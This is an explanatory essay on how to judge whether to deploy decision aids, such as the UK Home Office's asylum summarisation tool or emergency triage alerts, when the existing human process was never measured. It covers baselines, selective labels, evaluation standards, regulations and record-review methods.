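# Deciding whether to deploy a decision aid when the existing human process was never measured

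## What a decision aid is compared with, and why the comparison is often missing

A decision aid is a score, alert, recommendation or summary that software gives to a person who then makes the decision. Emergency departments use aids to pick out patients who need urgent attention, judges see risk scores before they set bail, and caseworkers read machine-written summaries of long files. People in each setting were already making these decisions without the aid, and the way they made them is the existing process. Whoever has to approve the aid needs to know whether it will improve decisions, which depends on how good the current ones are. The measured performance of the existing process is its baseline, and very often nobody has measured it.

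### An error rate with nothing beside it

In 2024 the UK Home Office tested a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which uses a language model to condense the transcript of an asylum interview into a short document for the caseworker who decides the claim. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way.

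Whether 9% is high depends on how well caseworkers do with only the transcript, since people reading 50 pages also overlook and misremember things. The tool would look like an improvement if specialists had found serious lapses in 20% of unaided readings, and a step back if they had found them in 2%. The Home Office published no such figure for unaided reading or for summaries written by people. When asked in Parliament in April 2026 about benchmarking and error rates, the minister responsible repeated the 9% and gave the number of cases that pilot participants had logged (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Outsiders cannot find out whether unpublished scores exist. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator ruled, in the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), that the department could withhold the information a requester had sought about the evaluation.

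The pilot had a comparison group. Sixty caseworkers used the summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without them in each phase. Those with summaries got through a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. To check quality, reviewers took a dip-sample (a spot check) of decisions from both groups. A similar proportion passed review in each, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed quality. It did not report the proportions or the number of decisions reviewed. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. If reviewers had checked all of these and passed about half in each group, the margin of error on the difference would still be roughly 11 percentage points either way, and a smaller sample would widen it. The similar proportions are therefore weak evidence that the tool did not reduce quality.

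The tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, draws on ministerial answers and freedom of information replies and puts the error rate in live spot checks above the pilot's. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. The pilot and the live checks used different marking schemes. In the pilot, missing information was enough to get a summary withdrawn. In live use, a summary fails if specialists find it useless for getting oriented in the case or give it a low score for factual consistency, but not if it leaves out the most important facts. The 22% may therefore well understate the deterioration. Neither it nor the pilot's 9% has a human error rate to compare it with.

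### People alone, people with the aid, the aid alone

Evaluating a decision aid involves three measurements: how well people decide alone (the existing process), how well they decide with the aid (the aided process), and how well the aid performs alone, with its output scored as if it were the final decision.

Whether to deploy an aid that advises staff depends on how the aided process compares with the existing one. Scoring the aid alone is cheaper and far more common, but it can make the aid look more or less useful than it is. Suppose nurses catch 60% of sick patients and an alert, scored alone, also catches 60%. The alert adds nothing if these are the same patients, but it could add a great deal if it catches many whom the nurses miss, provided the nurses believe it. Staff can correct an aid's mistakes, adopt them, or dismiss its good advice along with the bad, and these effects can be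 observed only when people use the aid.

The Home Office's 9% figure is for the aid alone. Its dip-sample compared the aided process with the existing one, but specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the pilot's caseworkers never had to deal with them. In live use, specialists check about three summaries in every thousand, on Illingworth's estimate (the department has not disclosed how many it produces). The Home Office therefore tested a different process from the one it now runs. It is also unclear how much reading the summaries replace. Ministers maintain that caseworkers still read every document, but the 23 minutes saved are on reviewing the transcript, and as Illingworth points out, caseworkers save that time only to the extent that they rely on the summary instead of the transcript.

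A developer's own accuracy test provides none of these comparisons. The developer typically runs the aid on past cases whose right answers have already been established and counts how often the aid's answers match. The best available method of establishing the right answer, such as a biopsy or an expert panel's verdict, is called the reference standard. Nobody makes a decision in such a test, so it produces an accuracy figure for the aid alone, with no other figure to compare it with.

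Even that number may not carry over to a new site. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 eye-imaging devices approved in Europe, Australia or the United States, and the 131 published studies of them. Of the 192 sets of patients in those studies, 87 came from publicly available collections, where disease may be more or less common than in an ordinary clinic and the images tend to be better. Researchers compared the device with human performance in only 29 studies, and they used no further reference standard in those, so they could not tell whether the device or the doctor was right when the two disagreed. The device's output affected patients' care in only 11 studies, one of which was a randomized trial. A silent trial, in which the aid runs on live cases while staff cannot see its output, tests the aid on the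 right patients, but it too measures only the aid's own performance.

### How few medical devices have faced the comparison

Regulatory approval usually leaves out the comparison with the existing human process. Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This compares the new device with an older one, not with the clinicians who will use it, and the older device may have reached the market in the same way.

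Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered trial (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026). The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit in 28 of those trials, and a process measure such as workflow in three. In the remaining three, which represent 0.2% of the devices, it was an outcome that matters directly to patients (death, serious illness or the ability to function). Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the 34 trials.

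The researchers searched public registries, FDA summaries and PubMed, and they acknowledge that they will have missed unregistered studies and any that manufacturers keep private. Their count is best read as what a hospital could find if it searched before buying. Even if they had missed nine out of every ten such trials, the true share would be only about 2%. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which used the FDA's own summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023, found randomized trials for six. Neither count shows whether AI devices are worse in this respect than other devices, since Abulibdeh and colleagues had no non-AI group to compare them with.

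### What an emergency department knows about its own nurses

An organization may keep good records and still know little about its existing process. Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients a year. Its nurses flag 800 for urgent review, and doctors confirm the condition they are looking for in 240 of those. Nobody follows up on the 9,200 patients who were not flagged. The department's managers are considering an aid for the nurses and want to know how well the nurses do now.

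| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses flagged | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Nurses did not flag | unknown | unknown | 9,200 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 10,000 |

Two measures do most of the work in judging a process of this kind. Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the nurses flag. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom they flag anyway. Each needs a number from the empty row. Write *m* for the sick patients whom the nurses missed:

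- sensitivity = 240 / (240 + *m*)
- false positive rate = 560 / (9,760 − *m*)

Based on the records alone, *m*, the number of cases the nurses missed, could be anything from 0 to 9,200. The nurses' sensitivity would be 100% if they missed nobody, and 240 out of 9,440, or 2.5%, if all 9,200 people had the condition.

No doctor would believe the lower figure, but even plausible assumptions about the 9,200 leave the nurses' sensitivity very uncertain. If 60 of them were sick, which is fewer than one in a hundred, the sensitivity is 80%. If 240 were sick, it is 50%, and if 960 were, about one in ten, it is 20%. Over the same range the false positive rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.4%, because there are so many healthy patients that counting several hundred more as sick makes little difference. The department can therefore be fairly sure how often its nurses raise a false alarm, but it has almost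 no idea how many sick patients they miss.

The only figure it knows exactly is that 30% of the patients the nurses flag turn out to have the condition. This can't be compared with the sensitivity in a supplier's brochure, which is the share of patients with the condition that the aid flags, although managers may be tempted to call the 30% the nurses' accuracy and compare the two.

Statisticians call the problem in the second row selective labels, meaning that outcomes are available only for cases decided one way. Here, patients are examined for the condition only if a nurse flags them, so the department does not learn whether the others had it. Courts have the same problem, since a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Statistical methods can sometimes narrow the range of possible answers, but collecting more records of the same kind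 cannot, because none of them would fill the empty row.

### Why nobody measured the existing process

The department in the example lacks only one piece of information, but real organizations tend to lack several at once. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the UK's independent inspector of borders and immigration, documents such gaps in the asylum system unusually well.

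Sometimes the outcomes exist but never reach the people who made the decisions. After the Home Office moved to a new casework system, it could not tell its decision-making units how appeals against their refusals had ended. Some units devised their own workarounds.

Other outcome data are never created, because nobody follows up the cases that went the other way. In asylum, these are the grants. A refused claimant can appeal, but a claimant who was wrongly accepted has no reason to, so the mistake stays hidden unless the department looks for it. In August and September 2025, its senior casework team reviewed 47 grants out of 348 and found that 37 did not contain enough evidence to support a decision. Tuckett describes this as one limited exercise, and a lack of evidence on file does not prove that the claimant had no right to protection, but the result is still striking.

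Staff also apply different criteria. Some units regularly used a streamlined process for granting claims, and at least one never did. Caseworkers told the inspectors that technical specialists gave them inconsistent feedback. The headline figure is also disputed. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory, the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. That eight-point gap in the baseline could easily be larger than any improvement an aid might bring.

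The main difficulty is that the only record of the right answer is often the decision itself or a colleague's opinion of it. No laboratory test can establish whether someone would face persecution at home, so Home Office reviewers score the reasoning in the file. Under their scheme, a decision can contain an error serious enough to fail it and still count as "probably correct." They put only about 6% in the bottom class, which is for decisions that are probably wrong or that mishandle special policies such as safeguarding. A commentary, *A quick one from me on the stats*, compares these figures with the tribunal's results for July to September 2025, when 39% of the asylum appeals that judges decided were successful. It concludes that the department is bad at assessing its own work. That may be right, but the two figures cover different cases, and neither is the share of all refusals that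 were wrong. The 6% is a share of sampled decisions in general, while the 39% is a share of refusals that claimants contested and where neither side withdrew before a ruling (37% of concluded appeals ended in withdrawal).

Medical evaluations can be circular in the same way. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, agreed with clinicians in 33% of cases in Denmark and in 12% of gastric cancer cases in China. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite these figures as a failure, and they may be right, but a system with better judgment than the local oncologists would also have disagreed with them often. In the eye-imaging studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed, the reference standard usually came from people grading the same image that the device had read. For 29 of 167 datasets it came from one person, so a device tested on those datasets could not have scored better than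 that grader.

The emergency department could make this mistake without noticing. Its records list 240 patients with the condition, and the nurses flagged all of them, because patients are listed only if a nurse flags them. Measured against those records, the nurses have a sensitivity of 100%, and each additional sick patient an aid found among the 9,200 would count as a false alarm.

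## Setting the standard the aid must meet

Managers should decide how good the aid must be before anyone collects data. If they choose the standard after testing, they can nearly always find one that the aid meets. There are four kinds of standard, and they require different evidence.

| Standard | What the emergency department would demand | What it would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Better than now | Nurses with the aid do better than nurses without it | The difference between the two |
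| No worse than now | Nurses with the aid fall short by less than a stated margin | The difference, plus evidence that the nurses are good enough to be worth matching |
| Above a fixed floor | Nurses with the aid flag, say, at least 80% of sick patients | The absolute sensitivity of nurses with the aid |
| Better outcomes | Fewer patients die or deteriorate | The difference in outcomes with and without the aid |

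### Measuring a difference without knowing the level

The emergency department does not know how many sick patients its nurses miss, but it can still compare their decisions with the simplest alternative, flagging nobody. Flagging nobody would miss the 240 sick patients the nurses found, spare 560 healthy patients a false alarm, and change nothing for the other 9,200. Correct decisions would increase by 320, or 3.2% of all patients. The increase would be the same whether the nurses missed 60 sick patients or 960, because flagging nobody would miss them too.

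Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) turned this cancellation into a general method in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. If two ways of deciding treat a case alike, its unknown outcome cannot affect the difference in accuracy between them, so the uncertainty comes only from cases where they disagree. Analysts lose this advantage if they first work out bounds on the accuracy of each way of deciding (the lowest and highest values that fit the data) and then subtract. The department could then conclude only that flagging nobody is somewhere between 89 percentage points less accurate and 95 points more accurate. Because the method compares the existing process with a fixed rule, it suits an aid scored alone but cannot predict what nurses will do when they use the aid.

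The wording of the standard can determine whether a department is able to check it. Suppose a change in practice found 24 sick patients on top of the 240. The relative sensitivity (the new sensitivity divided by the old) would be 264/240, or 1.10, however many patients the nurses miss. In percentage points, the gain would be 8 if 300 patients were sick and 2 if 1,200 were. A department can therefore check whether it found a tenth more cases, but to check whether sensitivity rose by five points, it would also have to follow up the patients nobody flagged.

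A fixed floor always requires that follow-up. It also ignores the existing process, so it can reject an aid that would improve on that process or accept one that would do worse. If the nurses catch 20% of sick patients now and would catch 50% with the aid, an 80% floor keeps the worse process in place. If they catch 95% now and would catch 85% with the aid, the same floor accepts the aid. Floors make most sense where an organization could stop making the decision altogether, or where the law sets a minimum that applies however the aid compares with the existing process.

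Standards based on outcomes are the most demanding, and they matter because finding more cases does not necessarily help anyone. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that developers should work backward from the outcome they want to change, since an aid benefits patients only if clinicians act differently because of it. One example is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG). The usual test, an echocardiogram, costs about 20 times as much and is far less common. If a hospital runs the model only on patients whose doctors have already ordered an echocardiogram, it may avoid unnecessary scans, but it will not find the patients whom nobody thought to scan. Finding them requires running the model on everyone who has an ECG, and its results among scanned patients are a poor guide to its performance in this larger group, because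 the disease is not equally common in the two. The hospital must decide which use it intends before it can say what would count as an improvement.

A single site often cannot tell whether an aid meets an outcome standard. A department that lost 30 patients a year to a condition could save ten of them and still be unable to distinguish the improvement from ordinary year-to-year variation. It may have to judge the aid by its accuracy instead, provided there is good evidence from elsewhere that patients do better when staff find the condition sooner.

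### The exchange rate between misses and false alarms

Counting correct decisions treats a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad, which leads to the absurd conclusion that the emergency department should stop flagging patients. In the framework that Guerdan and colleagues use, analysts assign a value to each combination of decision and true condition. Accuracy is the special case in which every correct decision is worth 1 and every error 0. Managers who set a standard in terms of accuracy have chosen those values, probably without meaning to.

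They can choose better ones by settling on an exchange rate, the number of extra false alarms they would accept for one extra true case found. Let *B* be the benefit of finding one more sick patient and *C* the harm of one more false alarm. A change that adds *T* true cases and *F* false alarms does *B* × *T* of good and *C* × *F* of harm. It is worth making when the good exceeds the harm:

*B* × *T* > *C* × *F*, which for a change that finds more cases is the same as *F* / *T* < *B* / *C*

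A change that finds more true cases is worth making if it adds fewer false alarms per extra case than the exchange rate, *B* / *C*. If that rate is 9, finding ten more cases would justify fewer than 90 extra false alarms. A change that loses cases has to prevent more than nine false alarms for each case lost. Managers can account for the price of the aid and the staff time it takes up by converting them to an equivalent number of false alarms and adding that to *F*.

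The rule does not depend on how many sick patients both processes miss. It can be applied to a policy of flagging nobody, under which the department would avoid 560 false alarms and lose 240 cases, or 2.3 false alarms avoided per case lost. Only someone with an exchange rate below 2.3 would make that trade, so if the department believes its flagging is worthwhile, its own rate must be higher.

The figure of 2.3 false alarms per case is an average, and finding additional cases will probably produce more false alarms per case. Nurses find the obvious cases with few false alarms, and the ones they miss are likely to be harder to tell from healthy patients. If an aid added 20 cases and 300 false alarms, the department's average would rise only to 3.3 false alarms per case, but the aid would have produced 15 for each additional case.

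The rate should come from the people who bear the errors. In the emergency department, misses harm sick patients, needless tests harm healthy ones, and delays harm everyone else in the waiting room. A supplier bears none of these harms. Managers can ask former patients, relatives and staff either how many healthy patients a doctor should see urgently to find one more sick one, or how likely the condition would have to be before they would want a doctor to see them urgently. The second answer gives a threshold probability *p*, at which the expected benefit of an urgent examination, *p* × *B*, equals the expected harm, (1 − *p*) × *C*, so the exchange rate is (1 − *p*) / *p*. Someone who answers 10% has a rate of 9, and someone who answers 5% has a rate of 19. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for judging prediction models, uses the same relation.

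If a person's two answers disagree, the interviewer should discuss them with that person. Disagreement between people is harder to resolve, and an average would hide it. If one group would accept 5 extra false alarms for each additional case caught and another would accept 20, an aid that adds 3 satisfies both groups and one that adds 30 satisfies neither. If the aid adds between 5 and 20, managers have to decide whose view prevails, and they should do so before they know which answer favors the aid.

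People are least likely to agree on how to weigh the two errors when those errors harm different people. A wrongly detained defendant loses their liberty, while a wrongly released one may harm a stranger. In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone proposed a ratio for criminal trials, writing that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Courts have never agreed on a ratio, but a court commits itself to one when it adopts a risk score with a cut-off.

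### Why "no worse than now" can be a weak promise

Many aids are meant to save time rather than improve decisions, and their sponsors want only to show that quality has not fallen. Medicine has a well-developed method for this, the non-inferiority trial. Researchers use it when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be wrong. They set a margin in advance, randomly assign patients to the established treatment or the new one, and call the new one non-inferior if the results rule out that it is worse by more than the margin.

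A non-inferiority trial cannot show by itself that either treatment works. If the established treatment had no effect, an equally ineffective new one would pass. Researchers therefore rely on earlier trials in which the established treatment beat a placebo, and they assume that it still works as well as it did then. The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses that earlier evidence to limit the margin, which is how much worse the new treatment may be. The margin may not exceed the whole effect that researchers can safely attribute to the established treatment, and it should normally be smaller, so that the new treatment keeps a good part of the benefit.

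No such trials exist for an unmeasured human process. An aid that left the emergency department's nurses as good as they are now would pass a non-inferiority test whether they catch 80% of sick patients or 20%. In the asylum system, where Tuckett's inspectors found only 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory, a tool that does not make things worse could still leave nearly half of decisions unsatisfactory. The Home Office's quality check on its summaries was too small to show even non-inferiority, since it could not rule out a drop of ten percentage points.

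Repeated comparisons can also let performance decline step by step, a problem trial specialists call biocreep. Suppose the margin is five percentage points of sensitivity and each new aid is truly two points worse than the one it replaces. Every aid could pass its own test, yet after five replacements sensitivity would be ten points lower, twice the agreed margin. To prevent this, a department can compare each new aid with the original baseline instead of its predecessor. That works only if somebody measured the original baseline, or if the department has kept an unaided comparison group (cases handled without the aid after deployment).

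"No worse than now" is a reasonable standard when there is good evidence that the existing process works and the aid brings some other benefit, such as shorter waits. Without that evidence, the department needs to either show an improvement or establish how good its nurses are.

### Who has to prove what

The argument for judging an aid against people is strongest where someone must make the decision whether or not the aid is used. A judge has to release or detain the defendant, and a nurse has to decide whether to flag the patient. If managers reject an aid because it makes mistakes, the staff will go on making their own. On this view, holding software to a higher standard than the people it would advise or replace means accepting avoidable harm because it is familiar. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with the decisions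 of New York City's bail judges and estimated that it could substantially improve on them.

But such a comparison needs a score, and people may be pursuing goals that the score leaves out. For example, a judge might detain fewer of the defendants likely to miss court and more of those likely to commit violence. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether their algorithm's gains came at the expense of other goals, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial disparities. Such checks address this problem, but researchers can run them only for goals reflected in the data.

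In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2023) ask whether what an algorithm predicts is a valid measure of what decision-makers care about. An algorithm may predict arrests better than judges do and still be a poor guide to crime. Similarly, the emergency department's files list as sick only the patients nurses flagged, so an aid trained on them would partly learn whom nurses tend to flag. It could agree closely with the nurses by missing the same sick patients.

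No target is perfect, and nobody has tested whether the nurses' own idea of who needs help is valid either. An imperfect target can still be useful if managers know which way it errs. That is a reason to examine the target before data collection begins, when doing so takes little work. A department that finds it badly wrong can stop before collecting any data.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) examines software that predicts what will happen to individuals and bases decisions about them on the prediction. It finds the same faults in all eight consequential uses it reviews, including that accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions and that the people affected have little chance to contest them. It concludes that developers should have to show that such a tool is not harmful. In its strongest form, the argument is that outperforming a bad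 process does not give an agency the right to make decisions this way, especially when changing the service might work better than predicting who will fail in it.

Human officials also make predictions, and theirs can be just as opaque and hard to appeal. If those faults disqualify an algorithm, they count against the official as well, and someone still has to make the decision. The objection also applies much more directly to bail than to the emergency department, where the aid would look for a condition the patient already has and a doctor would check the answer within hours.

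*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools. This challenges the usual assurance that a person remains in charge when an aid is used. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. His critics can answer that few existing processes would survive the same scrutiny, and that each month spent gathering evidence is another month of unaided errors. That answer assumes the aid would reduce those errors, which nobody has measured, so the lack of a baseline favors neither side.

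The right standard depends largely on what else the organization could do. If the only options are nurses with the aid and nurses without it, a fair comparison on a valid target should settle the question, and the aid need not be good in any absolute sense. If the department could spend the same money on another triage nurse, the aid has to beat that option too. It is reasonable to expect whoever proposes the aid to produce the evidence, since they are asking for the change and can usually arrange a trial. They should need more evidence when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo.

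### What current rules require

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, requires American federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying a "high-impact" system. The assessment must set out the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes." The agency may support its case with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis," so a written argument can take the place of a measured baseline. The benefit may lie in costs or customer experience, and the memorandum does not specify how large it must be. Limited pilots are exempt from these duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and staff follow the required practices where practicable, even though a pilot is often the best opportunity to measure the existing process.

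The larger gap is in the definition of a high-impact system, which covers only systems whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact include diagnosis, bail, asylum and federal hiring, but officials can rebut the presumption. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies in August 2026 that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally falls outside the definition. OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the output supplies a separate justification for the decision.

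Almost any decision aid could avoid the high-impact label that way, since a person always makes the final decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly influence an outcome even if an agency does not treat it as high-impact. Comparing officials who have the aid with officials who do not would help show whether those using it review the evidence independently, but OPM's reading allows an agency to assume that they do without making the comparison.

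Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist an officer even when the officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments must complete and publish a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before a system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions about how the department currently performs against its targets, what change it expects from the system, and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. Departments must also state whether they considered non-automated alternatives and whether clients, auditors or the press have complained about the existing service.

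These are nearly the right questions, but a department can answer them without knowing how often its officers are right. If its targets concern only processing times, a faster service would look like a better one. A department can even get a lower risk score by not knowing an answer, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, instructs departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know. On the risk questions, that option is the one that implies the least risk.

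The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a fixed minimum standard. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, test against metrics and thresholds that they define beforehand, and declare the results in the instructions for use. Public bodies that deploy such systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who might suffer harm and how staff will oversee the system. Neither duty requires a comparison with the decisions that staff make unaided. The duties were originally due to apply to uses such as asylum and public benefits from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

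In American medicine, the 510(k) route to market is a "no worse than now" test in which "now" means an older device. A chain of such clearances can slowly lower the standard, as a series of non-inferiority trials can. Some devices are also compared with clinicians. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, FDA guidance describes studies in which radiologists read the same kinds of scans with and without the aid. A buyer needs this comparison between the existing process and the aided one. But the radiologists in the study are not the buyer's own, and a hospital that does not know how well its staff perform cannot tell whether they would gain as much.

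## Reconstructing past human performance from records

The emergency department's nurses saw 10,000 patients last year, and the department has a file on each one. It can review a sample of those files, work out who had the condition, and estimate how many sick patients the nurses missed. The department could instead follow up new patients for a baseline period, as hospitals did in the 1980s before they tried a computer aid for abdominal pain. That produces better data, but nobody can use the aid in the meantime.

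### Choosing the files and hiding the answers

Managers first define the decision and when staff make it. Here, staff decide at the end of the triage assessment whether to flag a patient for urgent review. This definition determines what counts as a miss. A patient who falls ill two days after going home was not sick at triage, so managers also need a written timing rule, for instance that a diagnosis counts if a doctor makes it within 48 hours of the visit.

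A computer then draws a random sample from the complete list of patients. The sample has to include patients whom nobody flagged, because their condition is unknown. Incident reports and the cases staff remember are a poor starting point because they include only the misses that somebody noticed.

Reviewers should not know what the nurse decided. Whoever prepares the files removes the triage category and mixes in some patients whom the nurses did flag, since reviewers who know that every patient was unflagged may expect to find nothing. The flagged files also test the reviewers, because doctors have already established which of those patients were sick and the department can count how many of them the reviewers recognize.

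Reviewers should not know what happened to the patient afterward either. This is harder to arrange, because the later course of an illness is often the best evidence of what the patient had. One solution is to have a clerk apply the timing rule and record any scan or operation that confirmed the condition within 48 hours, while reviewers judge each file as it stood when the patient left the department. A confirmed diagnosis overrides the reviewers' opinion.

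At least two reviewers should read each file independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The third should also read some of the files on which the first two agree, because a reviewer who sees only the disagreements will miss any mistake the first two share. The FDA's draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) warns manufacturers about the same flaw in studies of diagnostic tests, and suggests applying the best available standard to a random sample of the cases where two methods agree as well as to those where they differ.

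Hospitals that review records to count cases of harm usually save time by screening first. In all eight studies in the systematic review *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, covering 74,485 records, nurses looked for warning signs such as an unplanned readmission, and doctors read only the records that had one. Such a screen is risky for a baseline because a missed patient who went home and never came back leaves no warning sign. If the department wants to screen, doctors should also read a random sample of the files that the screeners ruled out.

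### What nine missed patients imply

Suppose the reviewers check 500 of the 9,200 unflagged patients and find 9 who had the condition. That is 1.8%, and 1.8% of 9,200 is about 166 missed patients, so

sensitivity = 240 / (240 + 166) = 59%

Another sample of 500 files might easily have contained five cases or fifteen instead of nine. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method gives a 95% interval of 0.83% to 3.4% for the share of unflagged patients who were sick. That corresponds to 76 to 312 missed patients and a sensitivity from roughly 76% down to 43%. The false positive rate varies only between 5.8% and 5.9%.

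Before the review, the department's records were compatible with any sensitivity from 2.5% to 100%. Now the managers can be fairly confident that their nurses miss at least a quarter of sick patients. But the interval is 33 percentage points wide, and an aid that raised sensitivity by ten points would be a good one, so this baseline would be nearly useless for a before-and-after comparison. The department can still use it to judge whether there is room for improvement worth paying for.

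### Reading more files where misses are likely

Most of those 500 files belong to people with sprained ankles and sore throats. Reviewers learn more per file if they concentrate on patients who were likelier to have the condition. Suppose the department picks out 1,000 of the unflagged patients who had abnormal vital signs or returned within a week, and reviewers read 200 of those files and 300 of the rest. (Returning within a week is later information, but it does no harm here as long as the reviewers don't know which group a file came from.)

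| Unflagged patients | Number | Files reviewed | Sick patients found | Patients each file represents | Implied misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,000 | 200 | 33 | 5 | 165 |
| Everyone else | 8,200 | 300 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

The next-to-last column shows the reweighting, in which each file from the first group stands for 5 patients and each file from the second for 27. Without the weights, the overall rate would be 33 out of 500, which would imply that the nurses missed about 600 patients and had a sensitivity of 28%. With the weights, the estimate is again 59%, and combining the two groups' intervals conservatively gives a range of roughly 46% to 67%. This range is 21 points wide, compared with 33 for a simple random sample of 500 files. A simple random sample would need about 1,200 files to match it.

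Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 8,200 patients everyone assumes were fine. One sick patient among the 300 files sampled from this group would represent 27 misses and lower the estimate to 56%, with a range of 42% to 64%. Spending nearly all the reviewers' time on the high-risk group is therefore a mistake. The technique also works in a silent trial, where staff check a sample of patients whom neither the nurses nor the aid flagged.

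### Hindsight bias

The interval accounts only for chance in which files were sampled. It is accurate only if the reviewers judge every file correctly, and experiments suggest that reviewers often make mistakes, particularly when they know how a case ended.

In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues sent short written cases to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. Each doctor read the same account of a patient's care, with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome attached at random. For a patient with abdominal pain, 84% of the doctors who saw no outcome rated the care adequate, compared with 88% of those told that the patient did well and 44% of those told that the patient did badly. Doctors who saw no outcome estimated the likelihood of a bad one at 15%, while those who knew it had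 happened estimated it at 32%.

The effect did not appear in a headache case with excellent care, which doctors rated the same whatever the outcome. Plaum and colleagues suspect that outcomes sway reviewers more when the care was less than excellent. Knowing about a good outcome could also raise ratings. In a chest pain case designed to show poor care, 8% of reviewers called the care adequate when they saw no outcome, and 24% did when they learned that the patient recovered.

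*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a June 2023 experiment that found the same tendency among general practice supervisors at a Dutch medical center. Sixty-two supervisors graded trainees' diagnostic decisions from one to ten, giving an average of 5.25 when the case ended badly and 6.26 when it ended well. Experience is unlikely to protect reviewers from this bias. Banham-Hall and Stevens found in 2019 that senior clinicians were as prone to hindsight bias as junior ones, although one of their three cases showed no bias, according to the abstract in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* from St Emlyn's.

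These experiments measured opinions about the quality of care, whereas the department's reviewers only have to judge whether a patient had a particular condition. Hindsight biases that judgment less when a scan can confirm the condition. It matters much more if doctors diagnose the condition by weighing up symptoms, or if the managers also ask whether a nurse should have spotted the illness at triage. In those cases, reviewers who know the outcome will tend to find too many misses among patients who did badly and too few among those who recovered.

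### Reviewers who disagree

Raw agreement between reviewers is misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose each of two reviewers finds nine sick patients among the 500 files, and they have not one patient in common. They still agree on 482 files, or 96%, because both call nearly everybody healthy. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

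kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For these two reviewers it is slightly below 0.

Reviewers of hospital records agree moderately at best, and less when the question calls for more judgment. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), reviewers re-examined the records of 50 patients who had died. Kappa was 0.64 for whether an adverse event (harm from medical care) had occurred, but only 0.32 for whether it could have been prevented. Agreement also depends heavily on who the reviewers are. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six people assessed the same 50 reports of drug reactions, and kappa ranged from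 0.12 for one pair to 0.75 for another.

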